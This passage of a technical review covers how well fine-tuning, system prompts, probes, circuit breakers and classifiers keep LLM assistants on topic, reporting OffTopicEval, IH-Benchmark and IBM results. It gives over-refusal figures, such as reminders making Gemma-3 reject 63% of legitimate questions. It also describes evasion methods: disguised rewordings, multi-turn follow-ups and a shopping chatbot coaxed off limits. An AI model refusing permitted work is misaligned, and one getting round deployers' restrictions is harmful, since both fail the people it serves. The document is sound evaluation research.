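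Other ways of restoring abstention have made models decline more of the questions that have answers. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models that their developers had fine-tuned for better abstention. For one of them, Trust-Align 3B, the rate of correct abstention rose from 36% to 89%, but the model attempted only 44% of the answerable questions. It got 52% of those attempts right, compared with 50% for the model it was fine-tuned from. Its accuracy should have risen much more if it had been declining mainly the questions it would have got wrong.

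Tuning data can cause problems not only through new facts but also by repeating what the model already knew, as a large part of most domain data does. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) links this overlap to overconfidence after tuning.

### Medical models and their general counterparts

Most direct comparisons between specialist and general models come from medicine. The best argument for specialising is that it can reduce errors. *Tug of Watts* (2026) fine-tuned several sizes of the general model Qwen3 on medical material and found gains in most cases. The 14-billion-parameter version's score on a set of medical question-answering tests rose from 74.7% to 81.0%, which removes a quarter of its errors. In the accounting used earlier, this lowers e_in.

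But the gain is not dependable. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that biomedical models tended to beat general ones at around 8 billion parameters, but that this advantage did not hold at 70 billion. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, found that a specialized model did worse than a general one even at the smaller size. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text, on two tasks that used real health records. In one, the model had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. In the other, it had to judge whether a term was jargon that a layperson was unlikely to understand.

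| | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct definitions | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Correct judgements of jargon | 58.8% | 53.1% |
| Ordinary terms wrongly called jargon* | 1 | 367 |
| Jargon wrongly called ordinary* | 196 | 1 |
| Average confidence margin in these errors | 1.64 | 3.04 |

*Counting only cases that the other model got right.

The difference on definitions could be chance, but the difference on jargon is too large for that. Fine-tuning apparently led UltraMedical to treat almost any word in a clinical note as specialised. Random guessing would score 50% on this task, so neither model was good at it. The knowledge seems to have survived fine-tuning. Keng and Sun found that much the same parts of the network carried it in both models, and that adjusting the weight given to those parts closed the gap.

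The last row of the table, which gives the margin between the scores of the two possible answers, matters most for confident error. By the formula given earlier, the general model's margin of 1.64 corresponds to a confidence of about 84%, and the specialist's margin of 3.04 to about 95%. If a hospital sent every answer with a confidence below 90% to a member of staff, staff would see a typical error by the general model but not one by the specialist.

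Keng and Sun found the same overconfidence on the definitions task when they measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The specialist's accuracy fell below its confidence mainly on high-confidence answers, which users are least likely to check.

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports a similar pattern in larger models. Gemma 3 27B and its medical variant, MedGemma 27B, were about equally accurate, but in the confidence band where each model's confidence was furthest from its accuracy, the gap was 28 percentage points for Gemma and 71 for MedGemma. Each figure comes from a single band, which may contain few answers, so the comparison could exaggerate the difference between the models.

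*Fact or Guesswork?* (2025), by contrast, found that medical models were better calibrated than general ones on basic medical facts. Its general models came from four families, so differences in size and age may explain part of the result. One of its two medical models, Meditron-7B, was still overconfident in the middle of the confidence range.

Comparisons of hallucination mostly favour general models, though several compare unevenly matched models. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found that recent general models resisted medical hallucination better than specialist ones. But they compared models such as OpenAI's o1-preview with much smaller and older medical models such as MedAlpaca-13B, so the gap may reflect little more than overall progress in language models. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across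 5 Modalities* (2026) matched models by size. It tested two pairs of models that answer questions about medical images, one pair with 7 billion parameters per model and the other with 4 billion. In both pairs, the general model did better on every type of image.

As general models improve, a company that tuned a specialized model two years ago has to repeat the work on a newer base model or general models will overtake it. Digital similarly had to keep rewriting XCON's rules.

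Developers can also train models directly for calibration. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models to state their confidence on general-knowledge, academic and mathematics questions. The models also became better calibrated on medical and legal questions, although the training covered neither field. Their accuracy hardly changed. This kind of training could therefore give a hospital or law firm more trustworthy confidence ratings even if it includes no medicine or law. A specialist model that knows more about either field may still give less trustworthy ratings.

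## Assistants restricted by written instructions: the OffTopicEval tests

The most common way to make a specialist assistant is to give a general model a system prompt that lists what to answer and what to refuse. The model receives this prompt and the user's message as one text, with markers showing who wrote each part. Developers train the model to follow the deployer's instructions when they conflict with the user's. The prompt itself doesn't block anything, so the model refuses an off-topic question only if it detects the conflict and has learned this priority well enough.

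Public examples of chatbots straying outside their assigned topics are easy to find. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reports that the restaurant chain's agent answered coding questions until the company fixed it. McLaughlin and Holmes describe in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* how someone persuaded a shopping chatbot on Gap's website to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, which supplied the software, apologised to Gap. These anecdotes don't show how often restrictions fail, or with which models.

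### Twenty-one assistants and 3,351 exam questions

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 invented assistants, each restricted by its own system prompt. The prompts are long. One assistant, BankHelper, answers common banking questions and explains how to check a balance or activate a card. Its prompt has eight sections, which cover its identity, its role, what it may do, what it must not do, how to resist manipulation, a set sentence for declining everything else, sample answers, and a summary.

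Each assistant faced three sets of questions in English:

- **In scope.** ChatGPT wrote 50 questions for each assistant, and three people checked that every one belonged to its job.
- **Out of scope, asked plainly.** The researchers took 3,351 short factual questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from anatomy to international law.
- **Out of scope, reworded.** A language model rewrote those 3,351 questions for each assistant, so that they looked like part of its normal work. A second model judged that 98.6% of the rewrites kept the original content, and according to the paper a human reader can easily tell that they are still off topic.

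All 21 assistants got the same plain questions. To remove any that were in scope, the researchers had a small model compare each question with the prompt of one randomly chosen assistant. A few questions may therefore have been in scope for another assistant.

The benchmark's score combines the acceptance rate for in-scope questions, A, with the refusal rate for out-of-scope questions, R. R is the average of the rates for plain and reworded questions. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

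score = 2AR / (A + R)

Qwen-3 235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, accepted 99.05% of the in-scope questions. It refused 99.32% of the plain out-of-scope questions but only 28.70% of the reworded ones, for an average (R) of 64.01%. Its score is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77. An assistant that answers everything or refuses everything scores zero.

OffTopicEval gives plain and disguised off-topic questions equal weight, which suits some deployers better than others. Disguising a question takes effort, and most customers have no reason to do it. If only 1% of the off-topic questions that reached a real assistant were disguised, Qwen-3 235B would refuse 98.6% of all off-topic questions.

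### Which models kept to their instructions

The table gives English results, in percent, for some of the models. The first three and the smaller Gemini, GPT and Claude models are commercial products, and the others are open models that anyone can download.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain out-of-scope refused | Reworded out-of-scope refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.45 |
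| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 79.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 79.90 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 | 77.07 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.33 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 | 63.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.05 |
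| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 23.84 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 81.6 | 18.5 | 1.0 | 17.40 |

The two best models show that a system prompt can work well, even against disguised questions. But Lei and colleagues used another disguise, which they did not publish, to get Claude Opus 4.1 to answer a coding question while it was acting as a medical appointment scheduler.

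A company that tests its prompt on an expensive model and then switches to a cheaper one from the same developer could see very different behaviour. The three cheaper commercial models each failed differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly refused plain off-topic questions but accepted most disguised ones. GPT-4o mini refused nearly all off-topic questions, but also more than a third of the legitimate ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 78% of the disguised questions but only 8% of the plain ones, the reverse of what one would expect. Perhaps the disguises resembled the manipulation its prompt warned about, while a simple exam question did not.

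Very small models did badly. Qwen-3 1.7B refused fewer than one in five undisguised off-topic questions and almost no disguised ones. Above a certain size, more parameters didn't reliably help. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 scored 79.28, slightly higher than the version almost 30 times larger.

Some models can reason, which means writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Lei and colleagues' results on reasoning are mixed, although they concluded that it makes models more likely to accept off-topic questions. They tested seven sizes of Qwen-3 with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the score fell for five sizes, in one case from 79.28 to 42.12. It rose from 50.92 to 78.74 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 65.10 to 88.64 for the 30-billion one, the best result for any open model. For these two sizes, the researchers compared separately trained versions with and without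 reasoning, while for the other five they list a single model for both tests. How a developer trained the model may therefore matter more than whether it reasons.

The researchers repeated the tests in Chinese and Hindi. Qwen-3 235B refused disguised questions more often in both languages than in English, at 40% in Chinese and 62% in Hindi. The disguises were translated from English, so they may have been less convincing. Mistral 24B refused 97% of the disguised questions in Hindi, but it also refused half of the legitimate ones.

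### Which parts of the prompt did the work

Lei and colleagues also gave five open models only the first section of each prompt, then the first two, and so on up to all eight. The table shows results, again in percent, for two of the models at five of these lengths. The section names follow the order of the BankHelper prompt.

| Prompt ends after ... | Llama 3.3: in-scope accepted | Llama 3.3: plain refused | Mistral: in-scope accepted | Mistral: reworded refused |
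|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (1) | 99.5 | 18.4 | 90.6 | 6.8 |
| What it must not do (4) | 99.1 | 32.6 | 87.5 | 31.3 |
| Resisting manipulation (5) | 97.9 | 73.5 | 82.4 | 72.5 |
| Set sentence for declining (6) | 97.1 | 84.6 | 78.0 | 83.9 |
| Summary (8) | 96.3 | 70.7 | 71.7 | 76.6 |

When the prompt ended after the list of forbidden behaviour, Llama still answered two-thirds of the plain off-topic questions. The biggest gain came when the researchers added the section on manipulation. In BankHelper's prompt, this section also tells the model to discard off-topic requests and repeats the few subjects it may discuss. The last two sections, which contain sample answers and a summary, made both models worse. Since the researchers always added the sections in the same order, the gains could depend on position or length as well as content.

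Mistral's refusals came at a price. As its prompt grew, the share of legitimate questions it declined rose from 9% to 28%.

### After the first slip

A user can try more than once in a conversation to get an out-of-scope answer. Lei and colleagues tested this with five open models in the role of a human resources assistant. They first asked a disguised question that they knew the model would usually accept, then asked another out-of-scope question in the same conversation.

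Llama 3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. Gemma-3 27B and Mistral 24B still refused nearly all plain questions, but refusals of disguised questions fell from 74% to 23% for Gemma and from 93% to 29% for Mistral. Qwen-3 30B held up best on disguised questions, with its refusal rate falling from 95% to 70%. A likely reason is that the model processes the whole conversation before each reply, so an off-topic answer it has already given serves as an example. Testing each question in a new conversation would miss these drops.

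The starting rates in this experiment are surprisingly high. Llama refused 68.9% of disguised questions as a human resources assistant, but only 4.2% on average across all 21 assistants. If the two figures are comparable, its average for the other 20 was about 1%. A model that keeps one assistant on topic therefore may not do the same for another.

### Two reminders and what they cost

Lei and colleagues tried two remedies, each a short instruction placed after the user's message. The first, a restatement, has the model write the question in its simplest form, which removes the disguise. The second, a reminder, tells the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. Both then make the model say whether it will answer before it responds. This forced decision may account for some of the benefit, but the researchers did not test it separately.

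| Model | In-scope accepted: no remedy | Restatement | Reminder | Reworded refused: no remedy | Restatement | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 91.4 | 98.3 | 4.2 | 37.1 | 85.4 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6 | 88.6 | 86.2 | 24.0 | 73.3 | 96.8 |
| Phi-4 | 95.1 | 90.8 | 84.4 | 27.8 | 75.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7 | 92.7 | 37.1 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 63.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
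| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 81.9 | 56.6 | 37.3 | 70.6 | 93.8 |

The reminder raised Llama 3.3's score from about 54 to 95 with almost no downside. It also led Gemma-3 and Flash-Lite to refuse most disguised questions, but Gemma-3 then refused 63% of legitimate questions and Flash-Lite refused 43%. The effect can also vary by language. In Hindi, the reminder cut Mistral 24B's acceptance of legitimate questions from 67% to 19%.

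The benchmark's score understates this drawback because it gives in-scope and out-of-scope questions equal weight, whereas most people who use a bank's assistant ask about banking. The reminder lowers Flash-Lite's score by only 8 points. But if one query in ten were out of scope and half of those were disguised, then for every 100 queries the reminder would prevent about three off-topic answers and make Flash-Lite turn away about 36 more legitimate questions.

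Small-scale fine-tuning did not help either. The researchers trained two models on 2,000 in-scope and out-of-scope questions for ten assistants. Gemma-3 27B's score dropped by about 6 points, and Qwen-3 4B went from refusing 60% of the plain questions to 3%. System prompts were also weak in IBM's experiments, which involved much more training.

### Models of 2026

The models in OffTopicEval date from 2025 or earlier. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a test by the security company HiddenLayer, includes more recent ones. It gave 32 model configurations a rule in the system prompt, followed by a user request that conflicted with it. The models followed a rule to discuss only one subject 97.1% of the time. The average was 93.8% across four kinds of rule about topics and opinions, which also included avoiding a named topic and not recommending competitors.

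Among the newer models, Grok 4.20 with reasoning followed these rules 98.9% of the time, GPT-5.4 97.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 97.7%. Two open models, GLM 5 and Gemma 4 31B, matched them at 98.6%. Kimi K2.5 scored 89.0%, and the older Qwen-3 235B only 72.6%. In a separate set of requests that did not conflict with the topic rule, and so should have been answered, the models refused outright less than 1% of the time.

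These results suggest real progress, but the test was easier than OffTopicEval in one respect, because its users didn't elaborately disguise their requests. They either asked directly for something forbidden or asked for it indirectly in an ordinary-looking request. The test also had only 15 scenarios for the one-subject rule, so a model that always failed one of them would lose almost 7 points.

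McCauley and colleagues found that firmer wording helped, as it did in the experiment with BankHelper's sections. They tested rules of all kinds, not only rules about topics. Models complied 78.3% of the time when the rule was stated plainly, and 93.2% of the time when it had extra clauses, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. When the instructions also prescribed the exact refusal, the pass rate fell to 85.0%, because a model then had to obey the rule and give the right refusal. A chatbot required to decline with a set sentence may therefore fail a test even though it stayed on topic.

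### Obeying the scope and getting the answer right

OffTopicEval measures whether an assistant stays within its assigned scope. It provides little evidence about confident errors, partly because the models can correctly answer most of its off-topic questions. Lei and colleagues tested five open models on the original questions and on versions reworded to look in scope for BankHelper. Llama 3.3 answered 83.5% of the originals correctly and 71.3% of the reworded versions, and the other four models showed similar declines. Only about 1% of the rewrites changed the correct answer, so the rewording seems to have reduced the models' accuracy as well as their adherence to scope.

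These figures give a rough idea of what better refusals would achieve. Llama 3.3 answered about 96 of every 100 disguised questions. If its accuracy on BankHelper's questions is typical, about 27 of those answers were wrong and 68 were right. A perfect filter would have blocked them all, including the right ones. Llama answered about 30 of every 100 plain questions and probably got five wrong.

We learn even less about errors from the in-scope half of the benchmark. The 50 questions for each assistant came with correct answers, but the score depends only on whether the model accepted the question. An assistant could score 100 while giving every customer the wrong instructions for activating a card. In the notation used earlier, OffTopicEval measures the two refusal rates, f and r, but not e_in, the rate of confident error inside the scope.

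Lei and colleagues argue that a model that answers a harmless but forbidden question has lost control, and that this signals a risk of expensive failures like Air Canada's. But Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about the airline's own bereavement fares. That question was in scope, so an assistant that always stayed on topic would have answered it too.

A company may still want its assistant to refuse off-topic questions that it could answer correctly. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that explains how to configure a clinical research platform. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, even a medically correct reply could breach regulations or professional norms. That company should count every off-topic answer as a failure, but a company that restricts its model to reduce mistakes needs a different test.

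McCauley and colleagues also separate staying on topic from reporting information faithfully, and their results show that a model can be much better at one than the other. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite kept to its topic and opinion rules 97.9% of the time. When a user pushed against a rule to report information from a record accurately and completely, the model followed the rule 74.0% of the time. For DeepSeek V3.1, the figures were 95.4% and 64.8%. The reporting test measures whether models follow the rule under pressure, so it doesn't show how often they make mistakes without that pressure.

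### Assistants limited by their tools

A model may detect its limits more easily when they depend on what it can do as well as on what it may discuss. In *A Tool-Augmented, GPT-4 Chatbot for Real-Time Repository Data Analysis*, Chowdhury and Khan (2026) tested a chatbot that answers questions about software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The chatbot had two tools for fetching project data. Its published prompt lists the tools and includes an instruction to answer as best it can, but no instruction to refuse. Of 80 test questions, 14 needed information that neither tool could supply. The chatbot declined all 14, sometimes after up to five attempts to process the question.

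This is closer to abstention than to refusal, because the chatbot declined for lack of data. It could check using its tools, much as XCON could look up a part number in Digital's catalogue. But nobody tried to trick it, and the sample is very small. A chatbot that wrongly answered 19% of such questions would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting through 14 without a mistake.

Tools don't guarantee this behaviour. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that seldom recognised requests for a class of molecule outside its scope. The language model that graded its replies still rated them clear and relevant. These requests were much nearer the boundary than an exam question put to a bank's assistant, since only the class of molecule was out of scope, not the kind of work.

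The GitHub chatbot answered 65 of its 66 in-scope questions correctly. It missed a question about a range of dates because it used the current time instead of the date it needed, an error that no topic restriction could have prevented.

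## Models trained to refuse everything but their task: the IBM scoping study

Developers can use a system prompt to specify what a model should refuse, which leaves the model itself unchanged. They can also train the model to refuse, using examples of requests to answer and requests to turn away. The requests to answer are easy to choose because the developer knows what the assistant is for, but the requests to turn away have to represent everything else a user might type. Designers of dialogue systems faced this problem before chatbots ran on large language models.

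### CLINC150: 150 intents and everything else

Older dialogue systems used an intent classifier, a program that sorts each request into one of a fixed list of categories, such as checking a balance or booking a flight. The system then performed the matching action. A plain classifier always picks a category, so even a request that fits none of them triggers an action.

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset, now known as CLINC150, to measure how often classifiers catch out-of-scope requests. Crowd workers wrote 22,500 short requests covering 150 intents, and 1,200 that matched none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". When the researchers asked for out-of-scope requests, about 31% of the results were in scope.

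The most accurate classifier was BERT, an early language model from Google. It sorted 96.9% of in-scope requests correctly, but recognised only 40.3% of out-of-scope ones after training on 100 examples of them. With 250 examples, it recognised 59.2%. No system recognised more than 66% of out-of-scope requests.

The examples also had to resemble real requests. In one experiment, the researchers trained BERT as a separate filter, adding 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to its 250 out-of-scope examples. The filter caught 40.4% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 46.5% when they left out the Wikipedia sentences and used fewer in-scope examples instead. Wikipedia sentences are out of scope, but they don't sound like someone talking to an assistant. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) later found that models of this generation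 also did poorly on requests that belonged to a supported domain but matched none of its supported intents.

Newer models are much better at this. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fine-tuned on CLINC150. Haiku was given the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope", but no training examples.

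| | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests recognised | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| In-scope requests sorted correctly | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| In-scope requests wrongly rejected* | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| In-scope requests given the wrong intent* | 3.8% | 7.3% |

*Calculated from the published scores.

Claude missed far fewer out-of-scope requests but made more mistakes on in-scope ones. If every wrong intent leads to a wrong action, the two systems take the same number of wrong actions when about 11% of requests are out of scope. Below that share, the older classifier takes fewer.

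### The task IBM set

Yunis and colleagues, most of them at IBM, studied the same problem in models that write answers rather than choose categories. Let Q be all possible queries, D the relevant ones, R all possible responses, and ⊥ a rejection. A correctly scoped model is a function f such that:

f(q) is in R if q is in D

f(q) = ⊥ if q is in Q but not in D

They add that the answers to relevant queries must stay as good as before. Otherwise, a model that rejects irrelevant queries but answers relevant ones with nonsense would meet the definition.

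A model limited to one task should refuse nearly every possible request, so any set of examples leaves out most of what it should reject. Safety training also teaches models to refuse, but only a small part of what people ask.

### How each method works

The system prompt told the model to answer only requests related to the named tasks and to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else. It was two sentences long, far shorter than the prompts in OffTopicEval, where adding sections often improved refusal. The study therefore probably understates how well a prompt can keep a model to its tasks. All the other methods kept this prompt and added something to it.

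For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used the dataset's own answers as targets for accepted tasks and the refusal sentence for rejected ones. They added the training errors for the two groups together with equal weight:

L = L_answer + L_reject

Preference training uses two answers to each request and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. For accepted tasks, the researchers used the dataset's answer as the better one and a refusal as the worse, and for rejected tasks they swapped the two. A further term in the training objective discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

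A probe leaves the language model unchanged and reads its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. The researchers averaged each layer's activations over the whole request and joined the averages into one long list. They trained the probe, a small separate network, to accept or reject the request based on that list. The language model writes an answer only if the probe accepts.

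Circuit breakers change the activations instead of reading them. Other researchers designed the method to stop models from producing dangerous content. If a stands for the original model's activations on a request and a′ for those of the model in training, the two parts of the training error are:

accepted request: ‖a′ − a‖²

rejected request: max(0, cos(a, a′))

The accepted part is smallest when the activations stay the same. In the rejected part, the cosine is 1 when a and a′ point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations away from the direction that would have led to an answer, and the model often can't write anything coherent.

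After circuit-breaker training, one model scoped to sentiment analysis responded to a request to write a letter to its younger self by printing "words" and then "TV" over and over. Yunis and colleagues counted such repetition as a rejection. As with Mini-Enedina's gibberish, no user would mistake the output for an answer, but a company would have to detect it and display a proper message instead.

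### Rejecting familiar and unfamiliar kinds of task

The fullest comparison used Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, in two settings. In the classification-and-generation setting, the model had to accept six language tasks, including judging sentiment, summarising and writing stories. Its training examples of what to reject were mathematics word problems and exercises in working out the result of a described function. The math-and-programming setting swapped the tasks to accept with those to reject.

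Neither training set included question answering or general requests such as writing a recipe. The researchers used these to test whether the model would reject kinds of task it had not seen in training. The table shows the share of queries each method rejected.

| Method | Language tasks: valid | Trained to reject | Unseen kinds | Math and programming: valid | Trained to reject | Unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
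| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% | 4% | 100% | 93% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% | 26% | 100% | 64% |

In the language setting, fine-tuning worked almost perfectly on tests containing only the kinds of task used in training, but poorly on new kinds. The fine-tuned model rejected 95% of the mathematics and function exercises and only 1% of valid queries. It rejected just 28% of the unseen kinds, fewer than the model rejected with a prompt and no training.

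The probe and circuit breakers generalized much better to unseen kinds of out-of-scope queries, but they turned away more valid queries than the fine-tuned model did. Suppose 10 of every 100 queries are out of scope, all of unseen kinds. The fine-tuned model would answer about seven of the ten and turn away one valid query. The probe would let one through but turn away 17 valid queries, and circuit breakers would let two through and turn away nine. Circuit breakers rejected the same share of valid queries as the prompt in both settings, probably because their training preserves the model's existing behaviour on accepted tasks, including its mistaken refusals.

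Fine-tuning also gave the best answers in the language setting, averaging 0.46 out of 1 on accepted tasks, compared with 0.25 for both the prompt and circuit breakers and 0.21 for preference training. The score measures accuracy on classification tasks and overlap with a reference answer on the others, so some of the gain may come from copying the dataset's style. It doesn't measure how many of the remaining errors were confident. A developer who cares mainly about mistakes inside the scope could still reasonably prefer fine-tuning, even though it was the least reliable at refusing out-of-scope requests.

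### Why the boundary did not extend

At least two rules give the right result on every training example in the language setting. One is to answer the six accepted tasks and reject everything else, which is what the developer wants. The other is to reject anything that looks like mathematics or programming and answer the rest. The training error therefore doesn't favor the developer's rule. A request for a recipe can show which rule the model learned, because only the first rule rejects it, whereas both reject new mathematics problems.

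The math-and-programming setting fits this explanation. The model there learned to reject six varied language tasks, and a rule like "reject ordinary language tasks" also covers most questions and recipes. The fine-tuned model rejected 52% of the unseen kinds in that setting, almost twice as many as in the other. But the rejected examples were both more varied and closer to the unseen tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of similarity.

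The figures for unseen kinds are also imprecise. Each averages only two categories, with a reported spread of 16 percentage points around the 28% and 25 points around the 52%. Some general requests may also have been close to the story-writing that the language assistant was supposed to accept, so answering them would not clearly be a failure.

### More variety, larger models and finer scopes

Yunis and colleagues tested variety more directly with assistants that accepted only sentiment analysis. They kept the number of rejected examples at 2,048 but spread them over more and more kinds of task. Fine-tuning became much better at rejecting unseen kinds of task as variety increased. Circuit breakers had the advantage when variety was low. The probe did well throughout, although it sometimes rejected too many valid queries.

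Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples, so a developer with a limited budget would do better to collect many kinds of off-topic request than many examples of one kind. The Wikipedia experiment with CLINC150 suggests that the examples should also resemble requests users would send.

Among Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the larger ones generally did better. The probe did especially badly on the smallest ones, possibly because their activations pack the same information into fewer numbers. Even the largest is small by current standards, so the study doesn't show how far the problem persists in the best models of 2026.

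The researchers also tried much narrower scopes, such as accepting news summaries but rejecting other kinds of summary. This worked with nearly every method except the prompt if the training set included other summaries to reject. Without those examples, only the probe, circuit breakers and the combined method did well.

Training only on near misses could cause the opposite problem. When the only rejected examples were other kinds of summary, both methods that used circuit breakers were very poor at rejecting unrelated tasks, which surprised the researchers. Preference training did quite well. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that has learned to reject near misses will also reject plainly unrelated requests.

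No method came close to perfect when the researchers tried to get around the restriction, for example by asking a valid question and then an off-topic one. Circuit breakers and the probe worked best, but circuit breakers were hard to tune, and a small change in the number of training steps could change their results a lot. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless the rejected examples lack variety.

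### Classifiers in front of the model

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and put a separate classifier in front of it. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built one that reads the system prompt and the user's message and judges whether the message is relevant to the prompt. Because the classifier learns to compare the two texts, a company can use it for a new assistant without retraining.

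The researchers had no data from real users, so they used GPT-4o to write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half of them off-topic. They trained two small classifiers on a sample of these pairs. One encodes the prompt and message together, and the other encodes them separately and then compares them.

On about 17,200 new pairs, the classifier that reads both texts together caught 99% of off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off-topic. GPT-4o, when instructed to refuse, did nearly as well, at 97% and 94%. A method that just measured how similar the two texts were caught only 42% of off-topic messages.

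These results depend on half of the messages being off-topic. They imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 1% of valid messages. If only one message in 100 were off-topic, the classifier would catch it but also flag about one of the 99 valid messages, so roughly half of its refusals would be mistakes.

GPT-4o also wrote both the training and the test messages. Performance was consistent on messages written by other language models, but the same classifier caught only 68% of jailbreak attempts (messages designed to get round a model's safety training) when they were paired at random with system prompts. Almost any jailbreak attempt is off-topic for a specialised assistant, so the drop probably reflects an unfamiliar style of writing more than difficulty in judging what is off-topic.

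Real off-topic messages can be much easier. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. A language model first checks each message and refuses sales pitches, job applications and spam. If a question passes this check but the documentation doesn't answer it, the assistant should abstain, tell the user that the documentation has no answer, and direct them elsewhere.

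### Newer gates and the same boundary

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, return to reading activations but add a limit on false refusals. Their gate finds the layer of a language model where a simple weighted sum best separates in-scope requests from examples of out-of-scope ones. It then scores a separate set of M valid requests and sets its threshold so that it would reject only a chosen share ε of them. The chance of rejecting a future valid request is then at most

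ε + 1/(M + 1)

The limit is 5.5% when ε is 5% and there are 199 valid requests. The limit applies only if future requests resemble those 199, and it doesn't restrict how many out-of-scope requests get through.

The researchers compared this learned boundary with a method that measures how far a request's activations lie from those of typical valid requests. The table gives the share of test requests each method rejected.

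| Valid requests | Test requests | Learned boundary | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Text from a translation dataset | 100% | 100% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 94% | 92% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 40% | 0% |
| 38 banking intents | 39 other banking intents | 4% | 18% |
| 38 banking intents | The same 38 intents, paraphrased | 13% | 100% |

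The newsgroup result supports the same conclusion as the IBM study. The gate learned its boundary from a set of short questions and rejected only 40% of test items from a different source. It rejected 4% of requests from the 39 other banking intents, no more than the 6% it rejected in a control test where every request was valid. A separate test on Llama 2 7B had much better results on a similar banking dataset, so performance near the boundary seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

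The last row is the most worrying for a deployer, because every rejection there is a mistake. It covers valid requests that a language model had reworded without changing what they asked for. The distance method rejected all of these paraphrases but only 18% of requests for the wrong banking service. It detected unfamiliar wording, which is a poor guide to whether a request is in scope.

Shaheen and Mendelson's gate learns only from in-scope examples, so it can't overfit to particular kinds of rejected request. But it still needs a cutoff for how unusual a request can be. On CLINC150, they report that catching 95% of out-of-scope requests would mean rejecting 83% of valid ones with their smaller model and 48% with the larger. On other data, some of the gate's misses are hard to call errors. After training on business news, for instance, it accepted a story about Intel's profits that the dataset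 had filed under technology.

In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make models that answer questions about images refuse politely by adding a "refusal direction" to their activations. To find this direction, they recorded activations for out-of-scope questions with and without a refusal such as "Sorry," appended, and averaged the difference. They then trained a small network to shift activations in that direction.

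Their initial version refused 95% of out-of-scope questions but also 97% of valid ones. After they trained the network to leave valid questions alone, false refusals fell to 0.5% and out-of-scope refusals stayed at 95%. But the out-of-scope questions for training and testing appear to come from the same pool. Fine-tuning in the IBM study scored equally well on that kind of test but failed on kinds of task not seen in training.

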